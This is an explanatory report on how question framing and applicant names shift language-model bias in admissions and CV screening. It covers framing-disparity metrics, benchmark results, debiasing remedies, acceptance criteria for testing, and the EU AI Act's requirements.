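The February 2026 paper *DeFrame* gives the change in the gap a name and a general definition:

Framing disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

"Bias" can be any measure the tester chooses, such as the gap in admission rates above. The disparity can be zero when bias is severe but equal under both wordings, so the tester also has to report the two bias figures. For more than two wordings, the paper uses the largest difference in bias between any two of them. This difference tends to grow as the tester adds wordings, because each one could produce an extreme result by chance.

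For yes/no decisions, the researchers measure bias with a discrimination score, which compares a group with a fixed baseline group. The baseline is men for gender and White people for race. If *p* is the probability of a favourable decision, its log-odds are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The discrimination score is the group's log-odds of a favourable answer minus the baseline group's, averaged over all the questions. The favourable answer is "yes" to a positive question and "no" to a negative one. A positive score means the model favours the group over the baseline.

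Treat the percentages in the table as the chances of one woman and one man with the same record. Under the negative question, the calculation is:

- Woman: ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20
- Man: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41
- Discrimination score: −0.20 − 0.41 = −0.61

Under the positive question both have a 60% chance, so the score is 0 and the framing disparity is 0 − (−0.61), or 0.61.

Log-odds have an advantage when a model favours one answer word. If a preference for "yes" adds the same amount to every applicant's log-odds of a "yes", that amount cancels out when the tester subtracts one group's figure from the other's.

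The problem is worse when a model overlooks that the question has been reversed. Under the negative question, a *p* chance of a favourable decision becomes 1 − *p*, so the log-odds change sign. A score of +0.2 becomes −0.2, and the model appears to have switched from favouring a group to penalising it.

The score also magnifies differences in probability near certainty. A fall from 99.9% to 99% lowers the log-odds by 2.3, nearly four times the gap in the example, but would change fewer than one decision in a hundred.

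### Eight open models on yes/no decisions

The researchers applied these measures to 70Decisions, a set of 9,450 yes/no questions about people, with each person's age, gender and race stated in the prompt. They used Llama 3.3 70B to reverse the final question in each prompt, leaving the description of the person unchanged, and then inspected the results by hand. Eight open models, none newer than 2025, answered each of the resulting 18,900 questions once.

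The table gives the discrimination scores for women and for non-binary people, both compared with men.

| Model | Women, positive | Women, negative | Non-binary, positive | Non-binary, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.057 | −0.182 | 0.172 | −0.067 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.126 | 0.090 | 0.244 | 0.299 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.090 | −0.694 | 0.230 | 0.000 |
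| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.141 | 0.059 | 0.193 | 0.536 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.155 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.060 | −0.035 | 0.215 | −0.247 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.074 | 0.068 | −0.028 | 0.203 |

Under positive wording, all eight models slightly favoured women over men. All of them favoured women less under negative wording, and three favoured men. Five models were less favourable to non-binary people under negative wording, and three were more favourable.

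Qwen 2.5 7B had the largest change, from 0.090 for women under positive wording to −0.694 under negative wording. If a man has an even chance of a favourable decision, those scores correspond to a 52% and a 33% chance for a woman. But an average of −0.69 could also come from a model that treated women and men alike on 95% of questions and, on the other 5%, gave men a 99.9% chance and women 0.1%. Its score for non-binary people under negative wording, compared with the same men, was exactly zero, so it seems quite possible that a limited number of extreme answers about women produced the average.

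Qwen 2.5 3B scored exactly zero for both groups under negative wording. That is a reason for suspicion, because a model that gave everyone the same answer would produce the same result.

Gemma 3 12B's score for non-binary people went from 0.215 to −0.247, whereas Llama 3.1 8B favoured them under both wordings, at 0.244 and 0.299. The paper interprets Gemma's result as a switch in the group it favours. However, the model would also produce a score of similar size with the opposite sign if it overlooked the reversal. Free-text answers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

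It is uncertain how far these scores apply to admissions, because the benchmark pools 70 topics and the paper breaks the scores down by gender and race but not by topic. The relevant topics are those where the model has to weigh a person's record of achievements, such as offering someone a job or a university place. That excludes approving a loan, an insurance claim or a medical procedure, even if the person filled in an application form. Anyone reusing the benchmark for admissions should calculate the scores on the relevant topics alone. They should also resample whole topics for the confidence intervals, because the 9,450 questions are 135 variations on each of the 70 topics.

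The paper reports that framing disparity generally shrinks as models get larger, though not everywhere. The trend is hard to see in these decisions. For women, Qwen's disparity was 0.051 at 3 billion parameters, 0.783 at 7 billion and 0.082 at 14 billion. For non-binary people, the size of its disparity rose from 0.126 to 0.230 to 0.343. Gemma's disparity grew for both groups as the model got larger, and only Llama's shrank for both. The researchers also tested five models with 30 to 72 billion parameters and still found disparities, but they tested those models only on other benchmarks.

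Results on those other benchmarks rule out a simple fix such as always asking the positive question. On BBQ, which asks which of two people fits a description when the text gives too little information to tell, the eight models relied on stereotypes about twice as much when the question was negative. On open-ended requests that involve stereotypes, they gave more harmful replies when the wording was positive. An institution therefore has to test which wording produces the larger gap in its own task, for each group it cares about. Family income is an obvious characteristic to test, because some models strongly favoured poorer college applicants under neutral questions.

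### Summaries of the same CV under different names

Testers chose the wording in these tests, but when an institution uses a model to summarise applications, the model chooses the wording that a person or a second model then reads. Stony Brook University is testing this arrangement for its admissions staff. If the first model describes applicants differently depending on their names, the reader can treat them differently without seeing the names.

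In *Bias in the Tails* (April 2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues measured this with 1,073 synthetic CVs covering 232 job titles. They matched each CV with three real job advertisements and made eight versions of it, with a different name for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma) wrote two summaries of each version, for a total of 982,656.

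Every summary had four sentences. The first three reported facts from the CV, and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to call the applicant "they". In a software check, 99.6% of the summaries omitted the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun.

On average, the name made almost no difference. Group averages differed by less than one word in length and by less than 0.01 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences stayed well supported by the CV, and the kinds of task they mentioned differed by less than 2% between groups.

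The fourth sentence varied more, though mostly in a minority of extreme cases. The researchers measured its subjectivity and its agency, meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes the initiative. They used differences between summaries written under the same name as a baseline, and called a difference large if it exceeded 95% of the baseline differences. In the three open models, large differences were more common when the name changed than when it stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini stayed near the baseline.

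In one pair of summaries, Llama described the same candidate for a chief executive's job under two different names. In the fourth sentence, it credited the candidate with "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, but listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the name was a Black man's. A classifier scored the woman's sentence 0.08 for agency and the man's 0.90. Many readers would see a smaller difference between the two phrases, so the classifier may exaggerate some changes of wording.

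The researchers then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10 based on the original CV, the whole summary or only the summary's fourth sentence. Gemma wrote all the summaries in the table, and its fourth sentences varied most.

| Judge | Text | Average range of scores across eight names | Range of 2 points or more | Flip rate at a cutoff of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
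| GPT-4o-mini | CV | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemma | CV | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |

The flip rate here is the share of pairs of names that fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If *k* of the eight versions pass, the flip rate is *k*(8 − *k*)/28. For example, when three pass and five fail, 15 of the 28 pairs fall on opposite sides.

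Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the judges read the CVs. This pattern almost disappeared when the judges read only the fourth sentence, but individual scores became less stable. Comparing group averages would therefore make the fourth sentence look fairer than the CV, even though an applicant's result depended more on the name on the file when the judges read only that sentence.

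Overall, scores varied across the eight names about as much when the judges read whole summaries as when they read CVs. But in the tenth of cases where the agency of the fourth sentence varied most, 15.2% of applicants had scores that differed by 2 points or more across the names when the judges read the summaries, compared with 7.2% when they read the CVs.

Larger differences in agency were also associated with larger differences in fit scores, but this does not establish that agentic wording changed the scores. The researchers assigned the names, so they can attribute systematic differences between the summaries to the names. They did not assign the agentic wording, which changed along with the rest of the sentence. In the chief executive example, one version mentions working with the board and the other mentions finances, and a judge might have scored those skills differently however they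 were phrased.

A tester could check whether agentic wording raises scores by changing only the phrasing and keeping the skills the same. One version could use "the applicant managed the laboratory budget" and the other "the laboratory budget was managed by the applicant". If the first scores higher across many such pairs, the phrasing is the cause.

Much of the instability occurred even when the name stayed the same. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced a large difference in the fourth sentence, repeating the same name did too. If the two had been unrelated, the overlap would have been around 20%. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that names mostly amplify differences in cases that are already unstable. Summaries were more likely to vary for CVs with more past jobs, and generally less likely to vary for applicants who closely matched the job. Two names from the same racial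 group usually produced large differences less often than two names from different groups. The length of the names had no effect.

### CVs that models write for women and men

When applicants use a model to write their CVs, it can introduce a difference between groups before screening begins. *Automating inequality?* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 16 November 2026) studied both the writing and the screening of applications. Antipov (2026) describes it in detail in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. The researchers had six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3) write CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market. Each model wrote 60 CVs per occupation, for a total of 35,280. The researchers changed the applicant's gender and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

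The women's CVs more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess from the remaining text whether each CV was for a woman or a man. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This figure applies to the experimental CVs and does not measure how often an employer could guess a real applicant's gender, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out.

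Removing names from applications therefore does not remove gender from the text. But these CVs may differ in facts as well as wording, unlike matched pairs such as "passed 18 of 20" and "failed 2 of 20". A model that knows little about an applicant has to invent duties and achievements, and it may invent different ones for women and men. When the researchers supplied detailed education and experience, the differences in content became smaller. So the classifier probably detected some different facts as well as different wording for the same facts.

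The models then scored the CVs. Averaged over all occupations, the gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%.

A small gap in scores can matter at a cutoff. Suppose women score two points lower than equally qualified men on a 100-point scale, and 5% of men score less than two points above the cutoff. Women with the same qualifications as those men will all fall below it. In the occupations with the fewest women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the researchers' simulated first screening.

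Social bias in the evaluation contributed to the gaps, since changing only the stated gender on a CV could change its score. Differences between the text the models had written for women and for men also contributed. Supplying detailed facts reduced those differences, but the models still scored the same CV differently when its gender label changed.

How the prompt indicated gender also mattered. When it stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for men, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When only a first name indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 recommended more. Testing with explicit gender labels may therefore produce wrong results for a system that receives only names.

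Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, thinks the cancelling gaps explain why earlier studies of gender bias disagreed. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), he argues that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. The project's history is consistent with this explanation. Researchers at Bocconi University registered the experiment in May 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024). The abstract of an earlier version, by Elass, Gauthier, Nozza and Profeta, reported simply that models discriminated against women. The published experiment used newer models, so the breakdown by occupation may not be the only reason the result changed.

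Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found independent evidence for the pattern in Mexico. They had one language model score more than 14,000 synthetic CVs in six types of occupation, changing only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher under a man's name for jobs such as truck driver, while men's CVs scored higher under a woman's name for nursing and primary school teaching. Since the rest of each CV stayed the same, the wording of the CVs cannot explain these differences.

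The Bocconi researchers recommend auditing each stage and each occupation separately. For a university, the closest equivalent to an occupation is a subject. A model might favour men for engineering and women for nursing under one wording, and another wording might change the size of each gap. To measure those changes, the tester would need decisions about women and men under both wordings in each subject. With 200 applicants in each of these four groups, ten subjects would take 8,000 decisions before any repeat runs, and each subject's estimate of the change in the gap would still be uncertain by up to about 14 points either way.

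## Reducing the effect of wording

Remedies range from adding one sentence to the prompt to changing the model's internal calculations. In tests, several of the simpler ones made models less consistent, and some made them consistent only because the models began to admit every applicant.

### Warnings and examples

Echterhoff and colleagues tried three additions to their BiasBuster admissions prompts. None requires a second call to the model, though adding examples makes every prompt longer.

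- The warning is a single sentence: "Be mindful to not be biased by cognitive bias."
- The one-student example shows the same student under the admit question and the reject question, and tells the model that both should have the same outcome.
- The two-student example does this for two students and adds that one student's outcome may differ from the other's.

The table also includes a fourth remedy, in which the model rewrites the prompt before answering it.

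| Remedy | GPT-4, asked whether to admit | GPT-4, asked whether to reject | GPT-4 difference | GPT-3.5-turbo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 78.0% | −40.5 points | +16.5 points |
| Warning | 36.0% | 83.0% | −47.0 points | +3.5 points |
| One-student example | 42.5% | 83.5% | −41.0 points | +9.5 points |
| Two-student example | 37.0% | 94.0% | −57.0 points | +3.0 points |
| Rewritten prompt | 27.0% | 28.0% | −1.0 point | −8.0 points |

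Neither the warning nor the examples reduced the difference in GPT-4. If each rate comes from 200 students, the 6.5-point change after the warning could easily be due to chance, but the 16.5-point change after the two-student example probably isn't. That example ends with a convoluted instruction about which differences between the four cases to ignore and which to focus on, and this may have caused the larger change. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the same warning and examples all reduced the difference, and the warning reduced it more than rewriting did. A remedy that works on one model therefore may not work on another.

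Examples also distorted the admission rate. Llama 2 7B, which had rejected almost every student, admitted 99.6% and 100% of them after the one-student example. Echterhoff and colleagues rightly count this as a failure, although the difference of −0.4 points would look excellent if a report left out the admission rates.

### Rewriting the prompt first

In the fourth remedy, the model rewrites the whole prompt so that cognitive bias would not affect a reviewer, then answers the rewritten version. This requires one extra call per applicant.

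The rewriting mostly removed the positive or negative framing being tested, which remained in only 2.7% of GPT-4's rewritten prompts. In the published example, GPT-4 replaced "Will you admit this student?" with "What is your decision for this applicant?" GPT-4 was then answering much the same neutral question both times, so the two admission rates unsurprisingly nearly matched.

This is evidence of consistency but not of better decisions, because the students are synthetic and nobody had established which of them deserved a place. The consistency is also known only on average. Admission rates of 27% and 28% could mean that the decision changed for anywhere from 1% to 55% of students, depending on how much the two groups of admitted students overlapped.

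An admissions office controls the question it asks, so it can write a neutral version once, such as "Decide whether to admit or reject this applicant", and avoid the extra call. It would still have to test that question with the two options in both orders.

Automatic rewriting also changes the applicant's profile, which is riskier than changing the question. In the same example, GPT-4 dropped the student's gender. Many offices would welcome that, but the model could also leave out a failed course. Rewriting moved Llama 2 13B's admission rates from 0.2% and 6.2% to 35.5% and 31.1%, so it evidently changed more than the question. Anyone who uses this method has to check each fact in the rewritten profiles against the originals.

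Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*. In their method, the model checks each sentence of the prompt for bias, names the kind of bias and rewrites the prompt. It repeats these steps until it finds no more bias. A prompt that needs one round of rewriting takes about five model calls.

The researchers could measure accuracy because their tasks had known answers. One task was to classify sentences from American central bank meetings as favouring tighter or looser monetary policy. They planted misleading cues, such as a claim that most people choose the wrong option. Averaged over four kinds of prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy was 61.5% without help, 72.0% with a warning and 24.5% with contrasting examples. Rewriting once raised it to 92.5%, and the repeated method raised it to 95.0%. But with Llama 3.1 70B, rewriting once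 lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.2%.

These cues are easier to remove than the wording of a profile because they contain no facts about the applicant. Deleting the sentence about what most people think restores the original question, but a phrase like "failed 2 of 20 courses" can't be deleted without losing information.

### DeFrame

*DeFrame* aims at framing disparity, the difference between a model's group bias under positive and negative wording. Its method has three stages and uses four calls:

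1. The model answers the original question, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing. These are two calls.
2. It reads both questions and writes a one-paragraph guideline for answering them consistently.
3. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises the answer if necessary.

For 1,000 applicants, that makes 4,000 calls instead of 1,000.

On the BBQ stereotype benchmark, the method reduced framing disparity by 92% and the bias score by 93%, averaged over eight small open models. But the benchmark suits the method unusually well. The correct answer to every question the researchers used is "unknown", and the prompt that produces the guideline includes a request for a rule that the model should answer "cannot determine" or "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. The model can't give that answer to an admissions prompt that allows only "admit" or "reject".

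The yes/no decisions in 70Decisions-Framed are a closer match. The table shows the size of the framing disparity for women compared with men, ignoring its direction.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.783 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.239 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.051 | 0.141 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.050 | 0.003 |
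| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 | 0.126 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.006 | 0.063 |

The disparity shrank in five models and grew in three. On average it fell by 55%, but most of that drop comes from Qwen 2.5 7B, whose initial figure may reflect a few extreme answers. Without that model, it fell by 12%. The three models whose disparity grew all had small ones initially, so an office whose model already treats groups alike under both wordings could increase the disparity by adopting the method.

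Some of the benefit may be possible with fewer model calls. *DeFrame* also tested a simpler method, which takes two calls and only tells the model to check its first answer for bias. This reduced Llama 3.1 8B's disparity on BBQ's questions about race from 6.0 to 1.0, on a scale where bias runs from −100 to 100. But its disparity on gender rose from 3.9 to 5.1, and the full method lowered it only to 2.5.

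The guideline also says that identity traits must never affect the answer. A university whose policy gives weight to hardship would have to rewrite that instruction, or the method might undo the policy.

### Changing the model's activations

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Hwang and colleagues, who built the FRAGILE benchmark of slanted scenarios, developed a method named VALIGN that edits these numbers:

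1. The researchers ask the model which values it bases decisions on. They record its activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and reduce them to one direction, *w*.
2. They compare the activations for original and slanted versions of many scenarios. This yields four further directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which vivid wording and wording about time move the activations most.
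3. For each new decision, they add an instruction to look past the presentation and rely on core values. They then push the activations towards *w* and remove whatever lies along the other four directions.

If *h* is the original list of activations and α sets the strength of the push, the edited list is

h′ = (h + αw) − Σ [(h + αw) · vₖ] vₖ

The sum removes the part of the list that points along each *v*, much as setting a map reference's north-south coordinate to zero removes information about latitude.

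The next table gives average flip rates on FRAGILE for the three small open models that the researchers tested most fully.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to judge objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Instruction to rely on values, in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Full VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

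Hwang and colleagues conclude that simpler interventions increase sensitivity to framing. Telling the models to be objective raised the flip rate to just over 50%, and asking them to reason before deciding also raised it. But a flip rate near 50% may mean that the models' answers had become erratic, since two coin tosses disagree half the time. The researchers note that these prompts often changed the models' answers to the original, unslanted scenarios.

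A general instruction to rely on values, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request), gave Qwen nearly all the benefit of the full method and Llama about half. The same instruction placed directly before or after the scenario did not help Llama and made Mistral slightly worse. An office can add the instruction to its system prompt at almost no cost.

The full method requires no extra model calls, but it needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't normally provide. It can also make decisions less accurate. On conflicts between social roles, where the benchmark has a preferred answer, accuracy under value-laden wording fell by 18.8 percentage points in Mistral, to 42.1%, and by 7.9 points in Llama, but rose by 5.6 points in Qwen. On medical triage, accuracy rose in all three models. Pushing a model towards its own stated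 values could conflict with an institution's admissions criteria.

### Asking both questions

An office that can't make its model consistent can ask the model whether to admit each applicant and, in a separate conversation, whether to reject them. A person then decides the cases where the model's two decisions differ, and the rest proceed as usual.

With a flip rate of 20%, a person reviews 200 of every 1,000 applicants. At ten minutes per file, that takes about 33 hours, in addition to 2,000 calls to the model. The rule is practical only if the flip rate is moderate. At GPT-4's flip rate in the BiasBuster test, at least 405 of 1,000 students would have needed review. An office with a rate that high should improve the wording of its question first.

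The reviewer should decide before seeing the model's answers. Roy and colleagues cite a CV-screening experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

None of the studies above tested this rule on applicants, but it would predictably miss some cases where wording affects the decision. Suppose a model admits an applicant 70% of the time under the admit question and 30% of the time under the reject question. Asking each question once gives different decisions in 58% of cases. In the other 42%, the decisions agree by chance, split equally between admission and rejection, and nobody reviews the file.

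More runs close this gap but also send more applicants to review when the wording makes no difference to them. If the office runs each question three times and reviews every applicant whose six decisions are not unanimous, it catches 98% of such cases. But an applicant whom the model admits 95% of the time under both questions would then have a 26% chance of being reviewed, up from 9.5% with one run of each question.

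Repetition can't help when both questions lead to the same mistake. Suppose the phrase "failed 2 of 20 courses" lowers an applicant's chance of admission from 90% to 10%, whichever question the office asks. The rule would reject that applicant without review 81% of the time. A model that undervalues a group under both questions, or misreads a transcript, also gives matching wrong answers that no one reviews.

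To find such errors, the office can also review a random sample of the decisions that agreed. If 10% of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one error. If the sample contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Extracting the facts first

Another approach removes the wording before the decision. Software or a first model copies the facts from the application into a fixed form, and a written rule or a second model decides from the form alone. "Passed 18 of 20" and "failed 2 of 20" both become 20 courses taken, 18 passed and 2 failed. If the first stage fills in the form correctly, the second stage receives the same input either way, so the choice of phrase can't affect the decision.

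Little direct evidence supports this. Chen and Xiao's phrase-matching program made no errors only because their CVs described skills in phrases chosen in advance, which real applicants don't do.

The first stage is the weak point. On the checklist that Roy and colleagues used, the weakest model detected only 26% of the removed qualifications. If a model filled in the form that badly, even a perfectly consistent second stage would base its decisions on the errors.

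A tester can check extraction separately with little effort. The tester runs both versions of each matched pair through the first stage, and a program compares the forms field by field. Any difference is an error, so no one has to judge who deserves a place. Comparing the forms with the original fact sheet also catches errors that both versions share. Requiring a short supporting excerpt for every entry would make errors easier for a person to spot.

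The form should contain numbers, dates and excerpts, but no free-text assessment. A box headed "overall impression" would reintroduce subjective wording, like the evaluative fourth sentence in the summaries that Nghiem and colleagues tested.

A form suits transcripts and employment records better than personal statements. An applicant's account of why an experiment failed may show judgement that no field on a form captures. An office that values such judgement could use the form to check the factual requirements and have a person read the statement.

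### Acceptance criteria

A remedy should pass the same tests as the system it is meant to improve, with limits set before anyone sees the results. The limits below are examples, and an institution should choose its own based on how much an error would harm an applicant.

| Measure | Example of a limit | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate minus repeat-run baseline | 95% interval entirely below 5 points | Wording still changes decisions |
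| Overall admission rate | within 3 points of the intended rate | The remedy makes the model admit or reject nearly everyone |
| Validity under each wording | 95% interval entirely above 90% | Decisions are stable but wrong |
| Gap between groups under each wording, and the change in the gap | 95% intervals entirely within 5 points of zero | One wording disadvantages a group |

Suppose that after a remedy the flip rate is 12% and the repeat-run baseline is 10%. With 400 applicants, the upper end of the interval for the 2-point excess is 6.3 points, so the system fails. With 1,000 applicants it is 4.7 points, and the system passes. A system that passes could still harm applicants. The excess is the average squared change in applicants' chances of admission, so an excess of 5 points could mean that wording moves every applicant's chance by 22 percentage points. An office that finds this unacceptable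 should set the limit at 1 point, which corresponds to a change of 10 percentage points, and budget for a larger test.

The group criterion needs the most data. Testing whether the gap between groups changes by no more than 5 points takes more than 1,500 applicants per group under each wording. Group averages can also hide large differences between individual cases. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference overall between surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B, which had scored a software engineer's CV 85 under both the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected group, and the name Pooja Duraisamy, gave it 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy after they removed two qualifications. Some other differences favored the protected surnames. The tester should therefore report the largest individual differences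 alongside the group averages, and rerun those cases to see whether the differences persist.

Roy and colleagues recommend validating the model and the decision rule together for each job. For a university, that means testing the exact prompt, answer format and cutoff in each subject. The university should test again if it changes any of these, moves to a new version of the model or switches to a cheaper one. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so the admissions office should rerun a stored set of pairs at the start of every round. It should keep a second set that nobody uses while adjusting the prompt, because a prompt tuned to one set of phrases may fail on others.

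### What the EU AI Act requires

Annex III of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists high-risk uses of AI. They include recruitment, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and determining access or admission to educational institutions. The exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks don't cover systems that profile people.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and keep automatic logs. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. The Act sets no numerical limit on framing effects, but a test with matched pairs could provide evidence of robustness.

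The institution that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. Public bodies, including public universities, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Applicants significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. A university that turns a general chatbot into an admissions screener can become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

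The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as admissions and hiring. Institutions can find the date currently in force in the regulation's consolidated text.
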